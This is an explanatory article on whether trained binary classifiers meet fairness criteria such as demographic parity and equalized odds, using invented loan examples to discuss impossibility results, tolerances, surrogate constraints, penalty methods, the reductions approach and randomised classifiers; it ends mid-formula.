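# Does a trained classifier meet its fairness criterion? Why training can miss a fair solution, and how to check the result

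## What it means for a classifier to meet a fairness criterion

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as lend or refuse, interview or reject, and detain or release. Many classifiers in use come from machine learning, in which a training procedure fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes. Such a rule can treat groups differently even if nobody intended it to. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that leaving sex or ethnicity out of the data does not prevent this, because other features often predict them well.

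A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute of this kind. A fairness criterion is a stated condition on a classifier's decisions across protected groups, with a tolerance for how far the groups may differ. Researchers have defined dozens of measures that a criterion can be based on, according to *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022). A classifier trained to satisfy a criterion can still fail to satisfy it on new people.

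### One classifier, several verdicts

Most classifiers compute a score for each person, such as an estimated chance of repaying a loan, and then compare it with a threshold. A bank using such a classifier lends to everyone above the threshold. Raising the threshold excludes more people who would default, but also more who would have repaid.

The figures below are invented. Each group has 100 applicants, and the bank applies one threshold to all of them.

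| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (correct) | 45 | 30 |
| Would repay, refused (wrong) | 15 | 10 |
| Would default, approved (wrong) | 9 | 6 |
| Would default, refused (correct) | 31 | 54 |

The base rate of a group is the share whose true outcome is positive, here the share who would repay: 60% in group A and 40% in group B. (A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

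Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate. The bank approves 54% of group A and 36% of group B, so the classifier fails, with a fairness gap of 18 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires an equal true positive rate, which is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan. This rate is 75% in both groups (45 of 60 in group A and 30 of 40 in group B), so the classifier passes. Equalized odds adds a second requirement, an equal false positive rate, which is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. This rate is 22.5% in group A (9 of 40) and 10% in group B (6 of 60), so the classifier fails.

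The four-fifths rule comes from US employment law, and only its arithmetic applies to the loan example. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on selection procedures (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's approval rate is 67% of group A's, so the classifier fails this test too. The rule uses the ratio of the selection rates, while demographic parity uses the difference, so the two can disagree. Selection rates of 90% and 73% satisfy the four-fifths rule despite a 17-point gap, while rates of 2% and 1.5% violate it with a gap of half a point.

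The guidelines also do not treat 80% as a strict cutoff. Smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger differences may not count if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. When the numbers are small, one hire can change the ratio substantially. For example, if an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 60%, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 80%.

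The rule's official standing is weakening. In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes regardless of intent, violate the Constitution. The EEOC then listed the guidelines for rescission and projected that it would take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In October the White House was reviewing the proposal, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the guidelines, still allows disparate-impact claims, as the National Law Review stresses.

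Now suppose the bank wants demographic parity, so it lowers the threshold for group B alone until it approves 54 people there as well. This is a simple case of post-processing, which changes a trained classifier's outputs or thresholds without retraining. Suppose also that 6 of the 18 extra borrowers would repay and 12 would default.

| | One threshold (A / B) | Lower threshold for B (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
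| Approval rate | 54% / 36% | 54% / 54% |
| True positive rate | 75% / 75% | 75% / 90% |
| False positive rate | 22.5% / 10% | 22.5% / 30% |
| Demographic parity | fails | passes |
| Four-fifths rule | fails | passes |
| Equal opportunity | passes | fails |
| Equalized odds | fails | fails |

Which column is fairer depends on what you think the bank owes its applicants. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, objected to demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, demographic parity can rule out a classifier that makes no mistakes. A perfect classifier would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, so it would fail demographic parity and the four-fifths rule but pass equalized odds and equal opportunity.

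Checking any of these criteria requires only each person's group and decision and, for the two error-based criteria, the true outcome, so an outsider can do it without access to the model. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that situations with quite different causes can produce identical figures. Criteria of this kind can't distinguish such situations, even if one is fairer than another.

### The conflict between criteria

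When two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, no classifier can give them the same false positive rate, false negative rate (the share of would-be repayers refused) and positive predictive value (the share of approved people who repay). Chouldechova (2017) derived this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* from an identity that holds within any group, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a parallel result for scores.

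With p for the base rate, PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates, the identity is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the loan table, with one threshold for both groups, 45 of 54 approved applicants repay in group A and 30 of 36 in group B, so the positive predictive value is 83% in both. The false negative rate is 25% in both. Only the base-rate term on the right side of the equation differs between the groups, so the false positive rates must differ by the same ratio. They are 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 22.5% for group A and 0.667 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 10% for group B. Better training cannot remove this difference while the positive predictive value and false negative rate stay at these values.

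Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With these base rates, the identity implies that if the other two quantities are equal across the groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants is about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants.

Someone therefore has to choose a fairness criterion, and a reasonable guide is how the classifier will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to further review, and equal false positive rates for detention decisions, where a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended.

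### Why a criterion needs a tolerance

Hardt and colleagues wrote their criteria as exact equalities over a whole population and set sampling error aside. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) considered a finite set of records and found exact equality unusable for two reasons.

The number of people in each group limits which rates can be exactly equal. If a sample contains two people who would repay in one group and three in the other, the true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates can match only at 0 or 1. If the same holds for the people who would default, the only classifiers that pass equalized odds are those that give everybody the same answer, the one that is always right and the one that is always wrong. Larger samples do not reliably help. The loan classifier could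 match the two true positive rates exactly because the groups had 60 and 40 repaying applicants. Both numbers are divisible by 20, so the rates can match at any multiple of 1/20. With one fewer repaying applicant in group A, the numbers would be 59 and 40, which have no common factor above 1, and the rates could again match only at 0 or 1.

The other reason is that equality in a sample would not prove equality in the population. The gap that matters is the population gap, the fairness gap over everyone the classifier could be applied to, which nobody can observe directly. If a classifier has a true positive rate of exactly 75% in both groups, a sample with 60 repaying applicants from one group and 40 from the other would still show a gap of nine percentage points or more about three times in ten, by chance alone. A classifier with a real population gap can also show no gap in a sample.

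Woodworth and colleagues therefore relax equalized odds. They require that the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates, not exceed a tolerance α. The loan classifier's gaps are 0 and 12.5 percentage points, so it meets the criterion at α = 0.15 and fails it at α = 0.10. Woodworth and colleagues insist on comparing rates within each group because comparing shares of all applicants could leave a small group unprotected. If the people in group B who would repay made up 1% of all applicants, a bank could refuse every one of them and change the share by at most one percentage point.

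The size of the tolerance is a matter of judgment. Bell and colleagues suggest that a difference in false positive rates of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They also show how much a tolerance reduces the conflict between criteria. Suppose the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the accuracy may each differ between two groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by d. Then the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can satisfy the three conditions is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². For base rates of 30% and 50% and a tolerance of 5 points, the share is three quarters, though many of those pairs describe classifiers too inaccurate to be useful. Still, the impossibility result concerns exact equality, and it is a much weaker reason to give up on approximate fairness when base rates are fairly close.

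### Four steps at which fairness can be lost

Between choosing a criterion and treating people accordingly lie four steps, and a classifier can fail at any of them.

Step 1 is to ask whether the hypothesis class contains a classifier that is both fair and useful. The hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that a training procedure can choose from, such as all weighted sums of income and debt, or all settings of the weights in one neural network. It usually contains some fair classifier, because approving everybody satisfies equalized odds, though a classifier that does this isn't useful. Woodworth and colleagues note that for many populations and hypothesis classes, the only exactly fair classifiers may be those that give everyone the same answer, unless randomised classifiers are allowed, which draw their decisions at random with set probabilities.

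Proofs and computer searches can both help determine whether a fair model exists, but a search can establish less than it seems to. Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for selections of people that met three fairness conditions at once. In a US employment task with base rates of 44% for women and 49% for men, such selections existed at every size. In results for a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural and 9% for urban students, they found none. They inferred that a fair model exists when such a selection does, because some function could pick out the selected people. But some function can always do that, and their search used the true outcomes. It is harder to establish whether a model that uses only people's features could make the same selection.

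Step 2 is whether training finds the fair classifier. Training usually makes small adjustments to the model's weights, each in the direction that reduces a measure of error. A fairness criterion counts decisions, and a tiny adjustment normally changes none of them, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Developers therefore train with a surrogate constraint, a smooth condition that stands in for the criterion. For example, in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) bound the difference in average loss between groups. They report that no existing algorithm has guarantees for large neural networks under constraints of this type.

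The evidence on step 2 consists of proofs that the search is hard and controlled experiments on what training returns. A large gap after training does not by itself show whether step 1 or step 2 failed. If the class contains no useful fair classifier, the developer needs better features or a wider class. If it contains one that training missed, another training method or post-processing may be enough.

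At step 3, the classifier has to remain fair on new data from the same population. A flexible model can match the groups' rates on its training records partly by fitting chance patterns in them, and then show a wider gap on other people. This is fairness overfitting, and it is similar to the familiar drop in accuracy on new cases. Researchers detect it by measuring the gap on both the training data and held-out data, which come from the same source but were not used in training. Statistical tests on the held-out data then indicate how large the gap in the population could plausibly be.

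Step 4 is that the classifier continues to meet the criterion in use. The people it judges may differ from those in its records, which is called distribution shift, and a held-out sample from the old source cannot reveal this. Studies of imperfect audit data show how misleading a test can be when its records are out of date, mislabelled or missing a group. More direct evidence comes from the few deployed systems whose operators measured the fairness gap on real cases, as Amsterdam did when it piloted a model for screening welfare applications. Studies of how organisations audit help explain why there are so few, since a gap that opens after launch is found only if somebody keeps the records and checks them.

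## Proofs that a fair classifier can exist and training still miss it

Approving everybody satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, use constant classifiers like this to guarantee that the problem they study has a solution. But in the loan example, approving all 200 applicants is a mistake for the 100 who would default, an error rate of 50%, while the bank's single threshold made 40 mistakes, an error rate of 20%. The important questions are whether a classifier exists that is both fair and accurate, and whether training would find it.

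### Feasible error rates are not yet a classifier

Bell and colleagues also counted the combinations of rates that are arithmetically possible when false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values must all match between groups within a set tolerance. They rounded every rate to a whole percentage point and used a solver to list the combinations. The number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

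They also searched real data and found a fair selection of at least one size for 29 of 32 pairings of a prediction task with a protected attribute. They made 30% of each selection false positives, so the result does not depend on near-perfect prediction. In a task about travel times, fair selections existed at sizes from 5% to 55% of the sample, even though the base rates of racial groups ranged from 49% to 69%.

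However, a classifier has to produce its rates from people's features, and those features may not allow every combination of rates that is arithmetically possible. Suppose the bank knows only its applicants' shoe sizes, which have nothing to do with repayment. Whatever rule it uses, it will approve the same share of would-be repayers as of would-be defaulters. No rule based on shoe size can therefore reach a true positive rate of 75% with a false positive rate of 10%, even though that combination is arithmetically possible.

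The selections from real data have the same weakness, because the search used the true outcomes. Bell and colleagues end by asking how to find a usable model when one is mathematically possible.

### A fair classifier that post-processing cannot recover

Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which a fair and accurate classifier can be built from the features, but the common procedure of training for accuracy and then post-processing the result misses it.

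The example can be restated in terms of loans, with its parameter set to 0.1. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 would repay. Group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time, so 450 of the repayers belong to group A and 450 of the defaulters to group B. One other feature, say having savings, matches the outcome 80% of the time in both groups.

| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Most accurate decision |
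|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, savings | 360 | 10 | approve |
| Group A, no savings | 90 | 40 | approve |
| Group B, savings | 40 | 90 | refuse |
| Group B, no savings | 10 | 360 | refuse |

The most accurate rule ignores savings and approves everyone in group A and no one in group B. It makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10%. It is also as unfair as possible, since the true and false positive rates both differ by 100 percentage points between the groups.

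Post-processing now has to repair this rule using only each person's group and decision. Everyone in a group gets the same decision, so the decision adds no information beyond the group. Post-processing can therefore only choose what share of each group to approve at random. Repayers and defaulters in the same group then have the same chance of a loan, and equalized odds requires that chance to be the same in both groups. Because half the applicants would repay, the error is 50% whatever that chance is.

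Approving people with savings would have been far better. That rule approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. Its error is 20%, the lowest possible for a fair classifier on these data.

The information about savings disappeared when training reduced each applicant to a yes or a no. A model that reported probabilities would have given the four rows of the table 97%, 69%, 31% and 3%. Post-processing would then have recovered the savings rule with a threshold of 80% for group A and 20% for group B. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' theorem that post-processing loses nothing if it starts from the true probabilities or something very close to them.

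Keeping the scores is not always enough. No one can learn the true probabilities exactly from a finite sample, and developers usually restrict the hypothesis class to keep the model from fitting chance patterns. Woodworth and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which the class contains only single-feature linear formulas. Training to minimise the squared error gives everyone in group A a score of 0.9 and everyone in group B a score of 0.1, for a squared error of 0.09. Because all members of a group share a score, post-processing can again produce only a constant, which has a squared error of 0.25. Yet the class contains a fair formula, based on savings, with a squared error of 0.16. The same failure occurs if the formula can use both features but the total size of its weights is strictly limited.

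They conclude that training has to include the fairness criterion. In this example, a simpler remedy is to remove the group from the inputs, because training would then have to use savings. That works only because the example is constructed so that savings are equally informative in both groups, and real features usually are not.

### Why a constraint on the training sample is not enough

Woodworth and colleagues prove that training can fail even when it applies the criterion in an obvious way, by choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes among those whose gap in the training sample is within the tolerance.

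The proof uses a hypothesis class with one fair rule and many unfair ones. Suppose the fair rule misclassifies 8% of people in every group, while each of 1,000 unfair rules misclassifies 8% of the people in one small category, such as members of group B who would repay, and nobody else. If about 50 of 1,000 training records fall in that category, an unfair rule has roughly a 1.5% chance of making no mistakes on them, so about 15 of the unfair rules will look perfect. These rules also have no gap in the sample, so they pass the fairness constraint. Training then selects one of them over the fair rule, which makes about 80 mistakes in the sample. In the population, the chosen rule has a gap of 8 percentage points.

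In general, their theorem says that for some class and population, with probability at least one half, the chosen classifier has a population gap of at least

3 × log((H − 1)/5) / (4 × n × P)

where H is the number of classifiers in the class, n the number of training records and P the share of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. The numbers above give about 8 points. A larger class makes the problem worse, and more records from the smallest category make it better.

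The proposed remedy has two steps. The developer first trains on one half of the data with the constraint, then post-processes the result on the other half. The second step chooses only four numbers, the probabilities of a positive decision for each combination of group and original decision. This leaves little room for fitting chance patterns, so the guarantee on the final gap depends on the number of records in the smallest category and no longer on the size of the hypothesis class. Apart from constant factors, the guarantee requires no more data than merely detecting a gap of that size.

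Both constrained training and post-processing matter. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a gap of α, post-processing can remove the gap entirely while adding at most α to the error. After constrained training α is small, so the correction adds little error. In the savings example, unconstrained training left a gap of 100 points, so the bound on added error was also 100 points, which is too large to be useful.

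### How long the search can take

The two-step procedure makes good use of data, but its first step is to find the classifier with the fewest mistakes among those that satisfy the constraint. This is computationally intractable for almost any interesting class of classifiers. Woodworth and colleagues then asked whether an easier version of the task would help, using linear rules and replacing the count of mistakes with hinge loss, which measures how far each case falls short of being on the correct side of the threshold by a set margin. Standard methods minimise hinge loss quickly when there is no fairness criterion.

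With the criterion, the task is hard again. Let L* be the hinge loss of the best linear rule whose yes-or-no decisions satisfy equalized odds exactly. The theorem says that it takes exponential time in the worst case to find a classifier whose hinge loss is within ε of L* and whose fairness gap is at most α, when both ε and α are below 1/8. This holds even if the algorithm may return a classifier that is not linear, or one that is randomised. (The proof in the appendix establishes slightly less, namely that the time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features.)

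The result depends on an assumption about random K-XOR formulas. Such a formula is a long list of conditions, each requiring either an odd or an even number of K yes-or-no variables to be true. With enough random conditions, no assignment of values satisfies nearly all of them. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can certify this.

The proof gives a small group a hard learning problem. The computer scientist Amit Daniely had shown, under the same assumption, that there are data on which a linear rule makes few mistakes, yet no fast algorithm can find a rule clearly better than guessing. Woodworth and colleagues use these data for a group that makes up one sixteenth of the population. The other group contains only two kinds of people, and good decisions about them are easy. Without a fairness criterion, an algorithm could guess in the small group and still do well overall. Equalized odds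 requires similar error rates in both groups, so an algorithm that does well overall must also solve the hard problem in the small group.

Woodworth and colleagues responded by weakening equalized odds to a condition on correlations, a surrogate constraint that training can handle quickly.

### Why a penalty can skip the best permitted model

Many developers add a penalty to the training objective instead of using a constraint. They minimise error + w × gap, where the weight w sets how heavily the gap counts. Suppose training can return one of three models and the bank permits a gap of up to 0.10. The last three columns show the penalised objective for different weights.

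| Model | Error | Gap | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Compromise | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Equal | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The bank should use the compromise model, which is the most accurate model within the tolerance. But training won't select it at any weight w, because it scores better than the accurate model only if w is above 0.6 and better than the equal model only if w is below 0.4. As w increases, training jumps from the accurate model, which breaks the rule, to the equal model, which is fairer than necessary and makes more mistakes than the compromise model.

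Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that the same failure occurs in a continuous problem, where the error is cos x, the gap is sin x, and x can be anything from 0 to 90 degrees. If the permitted gap is 0.5, the best choice is 30 degrees. Any weight below 1 gives 90 degrees, where the gap is 1, and any weight above 1 gives 0 degrees, where there is no gap but the error is at its maximum. In general, a fixed weight can reach only the points where the trade-off curve touches its convex envelope, the curve you get by stretching a string underneath it. In a convex problem the whole curve lies on the envelope, so a suitable weight exists. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and checking whether the curve lies above its envelope at the permitted gap would require solving the constrained problem first.

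Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take a lot of work, because it is hard to tell from a weight what gap will result. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried hit that target, but a method that adjusted the weight during training hit it over a wide range of settings. They also object that a fixed weight makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing, since lowering the weight looks like routine tuning.

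A randomised classifier can do better than any of the three models in the table. For each applicant, the bank tosses a fair coin and applies either the accurate model or the equal one. Each group's rates are then the averages of the two models' rates, so the error is 0.15 and the gap is 0.10. This mixture meets the tolerance and makes fewer mistakes than the compromise model.

### The reductions approach

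Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, built a training method on mixtures of this kind. They search over all possible mixtures of classifiers in the hypothesis class. Mixing fills in the dents in the trade-off curve, so a suitable weight exists even if the class itself is awkward. With one constraint, the objective is

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + λ × (gap(Q) − tolerance)

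where Q is a mixture and λ is the weight. The method treats this as a game. One player, the learner, chooses Q to make L small, and the other chooses λ to make it large. In each round the second player raises the weight if the learner's last classifier exceeded the tolerance and lowers it if there was slack. The learner answers with the best single classifier for the new weight. At the end, the method returns a mixture of all the classifiers that the learner chose, each with equal probability.

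The three models show why this works. While the weight is below 0.5, the learner chooses the accurate model, whose gap is 0.10 above the tolerance, so the weight rises. Above 0.5, the learner chooses the equal model, whose gap is 0.10 below the tolerance, so the weight falls. The weight ends up moving back and forth around 0.5, the learner chooses the two models about equally often, and the result is close to the even mixture.

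The method gets its name because it reduces the learner's move to a more familiar problem, cost-sensitive classification. Every training record has one cost for a positive decision and another for a negative one, and the task is to find the classifier with the lowest total cost. Suppose the bank wants demographic parity, the two groups are equally large, and group A currently has too many approvals. The weights might then add 0.2 to the cost of approving anyone in group A and subtract 0.2 from the cost in group B. Approving a would-be defaulter now costs 1.2 in group A and 0.8 in group B. The algorithm that solves this problem needs no built-in fairness rules, and the finished classifier doesn't need an applicant's group as an input.

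Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture can come as close as desired to the lowest possible training error under the constraints. Halving the permitted distance from that minimum may take four times as many rounds. On new people from the same population, the guarantee is weaker for small groups. Under demographic parity, the amount by which a group's gap can exceed the limit typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training records from that group.

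All of this assumes a learner that always finds the classifier with the lowest total cost. For linear rules, Daniely's result implies that no fast algorithm can do this on all data, so the reduction only moves the computational difficulty to the learner. If the learner in the three-model example never found the equal model or the compromise, the weight would rise to its upper limit and the final gap would still be 0.20. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise smoother losses and do not guarantee the lowest cost. The method still removed most of the disparity on four datasets, usually with little loss of accuracy, and it matched or beat the other methods they tried.

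The approach covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that it does not cover equal positive predictive values. The positive predictive value is a rate among approved people, and who is approved depends on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues adapted the approach to decisions with more than two possible outcomes.

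### Deciding people's cases by lot

If the two models disagree about an applicant, a bank that uses the even mixture has to tell that applicant that a coin toss decided their case. One model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 20%, so they disagree on 10% to 30% of applicants.

*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example that shows both what a lottery can gain and why people might resent it. Scaled to 800 loan applicants, the example has an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of 400 each. Everyone in the advantaged group looks the same to the bank, and 300 of them would repay. In the disadvantaged group, 200 people look like the advantaged group, and 100 of those would repay. The other 200 look different, and none of them would repay.

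A bank that wants demographic parity and treats identical applicants identically must approve all or none of the advantaged group, and therefore all or none of the disadvantaged group. Either way, the error is 50%. With a lottery, the bank can approve a random half of the advantaged group and everyone in the disadvantaged group who looks the same as the advantaged applicants. Both groups then have an approval rate of 50%, and the error falls to 37.5%. But the bank randomly refuses 200 advantaged applicants with a 75% chance of repaying, while it approves all 200 disadvantaged applicants with a 50% chance.

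*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects the objections to such lotteries. A lottery ignores information the decision maker already has. It is unfair within a group because it harms people at random, whether or not they are harder to judge. And if its only effect is to make decisions about the better-served group less accurate, no group prefers the result. This last objection is the most serious, but it is aimed at post-processing that leaves the worse-served group's decisions unchanged and adds random mistakes to the other group's. It may not apply to the even mixture, which combines two models that both predict repayment and may change the decisions in both groups.

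The lottery may also give the same person a different answer on another day, which *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) counts as a violation of intuitive fairness. This gives people a reason to reapply, since someone with a 50% chance of approval who applies three times has an 88% chance of being approved at least once. The bank could avoid this by replacing the lottery with a fixed rule that has nearly the same overall rates. But an earlier method for creating such a rule typically gives similar people very different decisions, so a small change in someone's income could reverse the outcome for no good reason.

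Agarwal and colleagues offer another way to obtain a deterministic classifier. The developer tries a grid of weights, trains one model for each and keeps the one with the best trade-off. They accept that this model may be less accurate or violate the constraint slightly. The method amounts to searching over fixed penalties, so in the three-model example it would find the accurate model and the equal one but never the compromise. It also requires training many more models as the number of groups grows. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

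How much a lottery helps depends on how many people share a score. In Agarwal and Deshpande's example, all 400 members of the advantaged group have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. If their scores all differed, the bank could approve the top half. Agarwal and Deshpande cite earlier work showing that when scores are spread smoothly over the whole range, a separate threshold for each group is optimal for demographic parity, without a lottery. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) also links the advantage of randomised classifiers to clusters of identical scores, though for performance measures in general rather than fairness.

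More information can separate people who look the same to a classifier. Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose classifiers that collect additional features about groups or individuals who are harder to judge. On data that included a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, their method achieved equalized odds without randomising decisions, and its error rates were substantially lower than those of randomised alternatives with the same information budget. The method is attractive when the decision maker can ask for more information, but collecting it costs money and may intrude on people's privacy.

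### Worst cases and ordinary data

A worst-case hardness proof only has to show that every fast algorithm fails on one kind of data. The data in the hardness theorem come from a problem designed to be hard, and we have no particular reason to expect loan records to resemble them. Daniely's result is also a worst-case result, for linear classifiers without any fairness criterion, yet people routinely train useful linear classifiers.

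Results on benchmark data are much better than one might expect from the hardness theorem. Celis and colleagues report near-perfect fairness on several measures, often with a small loss of accuracy, in experiments on income, credit and reoffending data. They also prove that their method is efficient. This does not contradict the hardness theorem, because they allow every possible classifier and assume that the algorithm can look up the probability of any event in the population. On the data in the hardness theorem, learning those probabilities is the difficult part.

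Benchmark results, however, don't show whether training missed a better fair model. A trained model might have a small fairness gap and an error of 20% while the hypothesis class also contains an equally fair model with an error of 15%. Woodworth and colleagues knew what training had missed only because they had constructed the population themselves.

The savings example seems the most likely of these failures to occur in practice. It requires only an unfair feature that is slightly more predictive than a fair one and a model with too little capacity to use both, and it doesn't depend on a hard puzzle. A developer can look for it by post-processing the scores instead of the yes-or-no decisions, and by training a second model with the fairness constraint included. If the second model has a much lower error at the same fairness gap on held-out data, the original training probably discarded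 useful information. If the errors are similar, there may still be a better model that neither method found.

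## When the condition used in training is not the criterion

A fairness criterion is calculated by counting decisions, and a small change in a model's weights usually changes none of them. If the bank approves scores above zero, for example, raising someone's score from −0.30 to −0.29 doesn't change their group's approval rate. The gradient of that rate, the slope that training follows, is therefore zero almost everywhere, as Cotter, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018). Adding the fairness gap itself to the objective would not change the training steps.

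### The main surrogates

For demographic parity, the gap between two groups is

gap = average of 1[s > 0] over group A − average of 1[s > 0] over group B

where s is an applicant's score and 1[s > 0] is 1 if the bank approves the applicant and 0 if not. A surrogate constraint replaces 1[s > 0] with a function that changes gradually with the score. For equal opportunity, the averages cover only the people who would repay.

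An invented example shows how much the choice of function matters. Four applicants in group A have scores of +1, +1, +1 and −3, and four in group B have −1, −1, −1 and +3. The bank approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B, so the true gap is 0.50.

| Surrogate | Function that replaces the count | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | s | 0 |
| Convex-concave | min(0, s) | 0 |
| Hinge bounds | max(s + 1, 0) from above, min(s, 1) from below | between −1 and 2 |
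| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−ws)) | 0.12 if w = 1, 0.49 if w = 5 |
| Tanh | tanh(c × max(0, s)) | 0.32 if c = 1, 0.50 if c = 3 |

The linear surrogate comes from *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015), which limits the covariance between people's group and their signed distance from the decision boundary. This amounts to requiring the groups to have nearly equal average scores. For a linear model the constraint is convex, so standard solvers can find the best permitted model. In tests on real data, it gave fine control over fairness, often with only a small loss of accuracy. But two groups can have equal average scores and different approval rates. In the example, the one refused person in group A has a score low enough to cancel out the scores of three approved people.

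The convex-concave surrogate, from a later paper by the same group, ignores how far above zero an approved person's score is, but still counts how far below zero a refused person's score is. One refusal at −3 in group A therefore balances three refusals at −1 in group B. The surrogate is also harder to use, because the problem is no longer convex and the known methods find only local optima.

The hinge bounds come from writing the gap as the share of group A approved plus the share of group B refused, minus 1. Because both shares are added, replacing the count in each with a function that always lies above it gives an upper bound on the gap, and replacing it with one that always lies below it gives a lower bound. In the example, the bounds are valid but too wide to be informative.

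The sigmoid and tanh forms stay between 0 and 1, so nobody can count for more than one person. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) proposed the tanh form and proved that it approaches the exact count as c grows. Making either curve steeper near zero flattens it farther out, which weakens the gradient there. At a score of 3, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.045 if w = 1 but about 0.0000015 if w = 5, so an applicant with that score contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The tanh form is flat below zero, so people the bank refuses contribute nothing.

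### Satisfying the surrogate and failing the criterion

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) argued that this is a general weakness of the surrogates then in use. They showed that a model can satisfy many of these relaxed constraints and still be "surprisingly unfair".

Padh and colleagues illustrated this with similar synthetic data with two features. They varied the slope and intercept of a straight-line classifier and plotted the true gap and the value of each surrogate for every combination. The linear and convex-concave surrogates were poor indicators of which lines were fair, and the tanh surrogate was the most accurate.

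Lohaus and colleagues' own method adds a convex surrogate to the objective as a penalty and searches for a weight on it that makes the classifier fair. The objective is strongly convex, so it has exactly one lowest point for each weight, and that point moves continuously as the weight changes. This rules out the sudden jump between models in the earlier three-model example. If one weight leaves a gap in favour of group A and another leaves one in favour of group B, some weight between them should leave no gap, and the search can find it by repeatedly halving the interval. Padh and colleagues object that the method requires strong conditions on the classifier. Neural networks do not meet these conditions because their training objectives are not convex.

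### Satisfying the criterion and failing the surrogate

A surrogate can also rule out a classifier that is fair. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives examples of both failures with a linear surrogate. In one dataset, a classifier has a surrogate gap of 0 but a true gap of 0.25. In the other, a classifier has a true gap of 0 but a surrogate gap of 0.5, so training with a strict surrogate constraint would never return it.

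Scores of +2, +2, −1 and −1 in one group and +1, +1, −1 and −1 in the other would produce the second result. The bank approves half of each group, but the average scores are 0.5 and 0. This could easily happen with real applicants, because it only requires the approved people in one group to be lower-risk than those in the other. Training would then have to distort the scores to equalise the averages, and might change some decisions without making them fairer.

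Zhang, Wu and Wu tried to connect the two quantities with a theorem that uses the most extreme gaps any classifier could have on the data, G⁻ in one direction and G⁺ in the other. The classifier with the largest gap approves exactly the people whose features make them more likely than average to belong to group A. If even that gap is within the tolerance, no constraint is necessary. For example, if 51 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women have high grades, a college that looks only at whether grades are high or low cannot produce a gap of more than 3 points.

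When a constraint is necessary, the theorem bounds the true gap:

gap ≤ G⁻ + ψ⁻¹(U − U_min)

gap ≥ G⁺ − ψ⁻¹(L_max − L)

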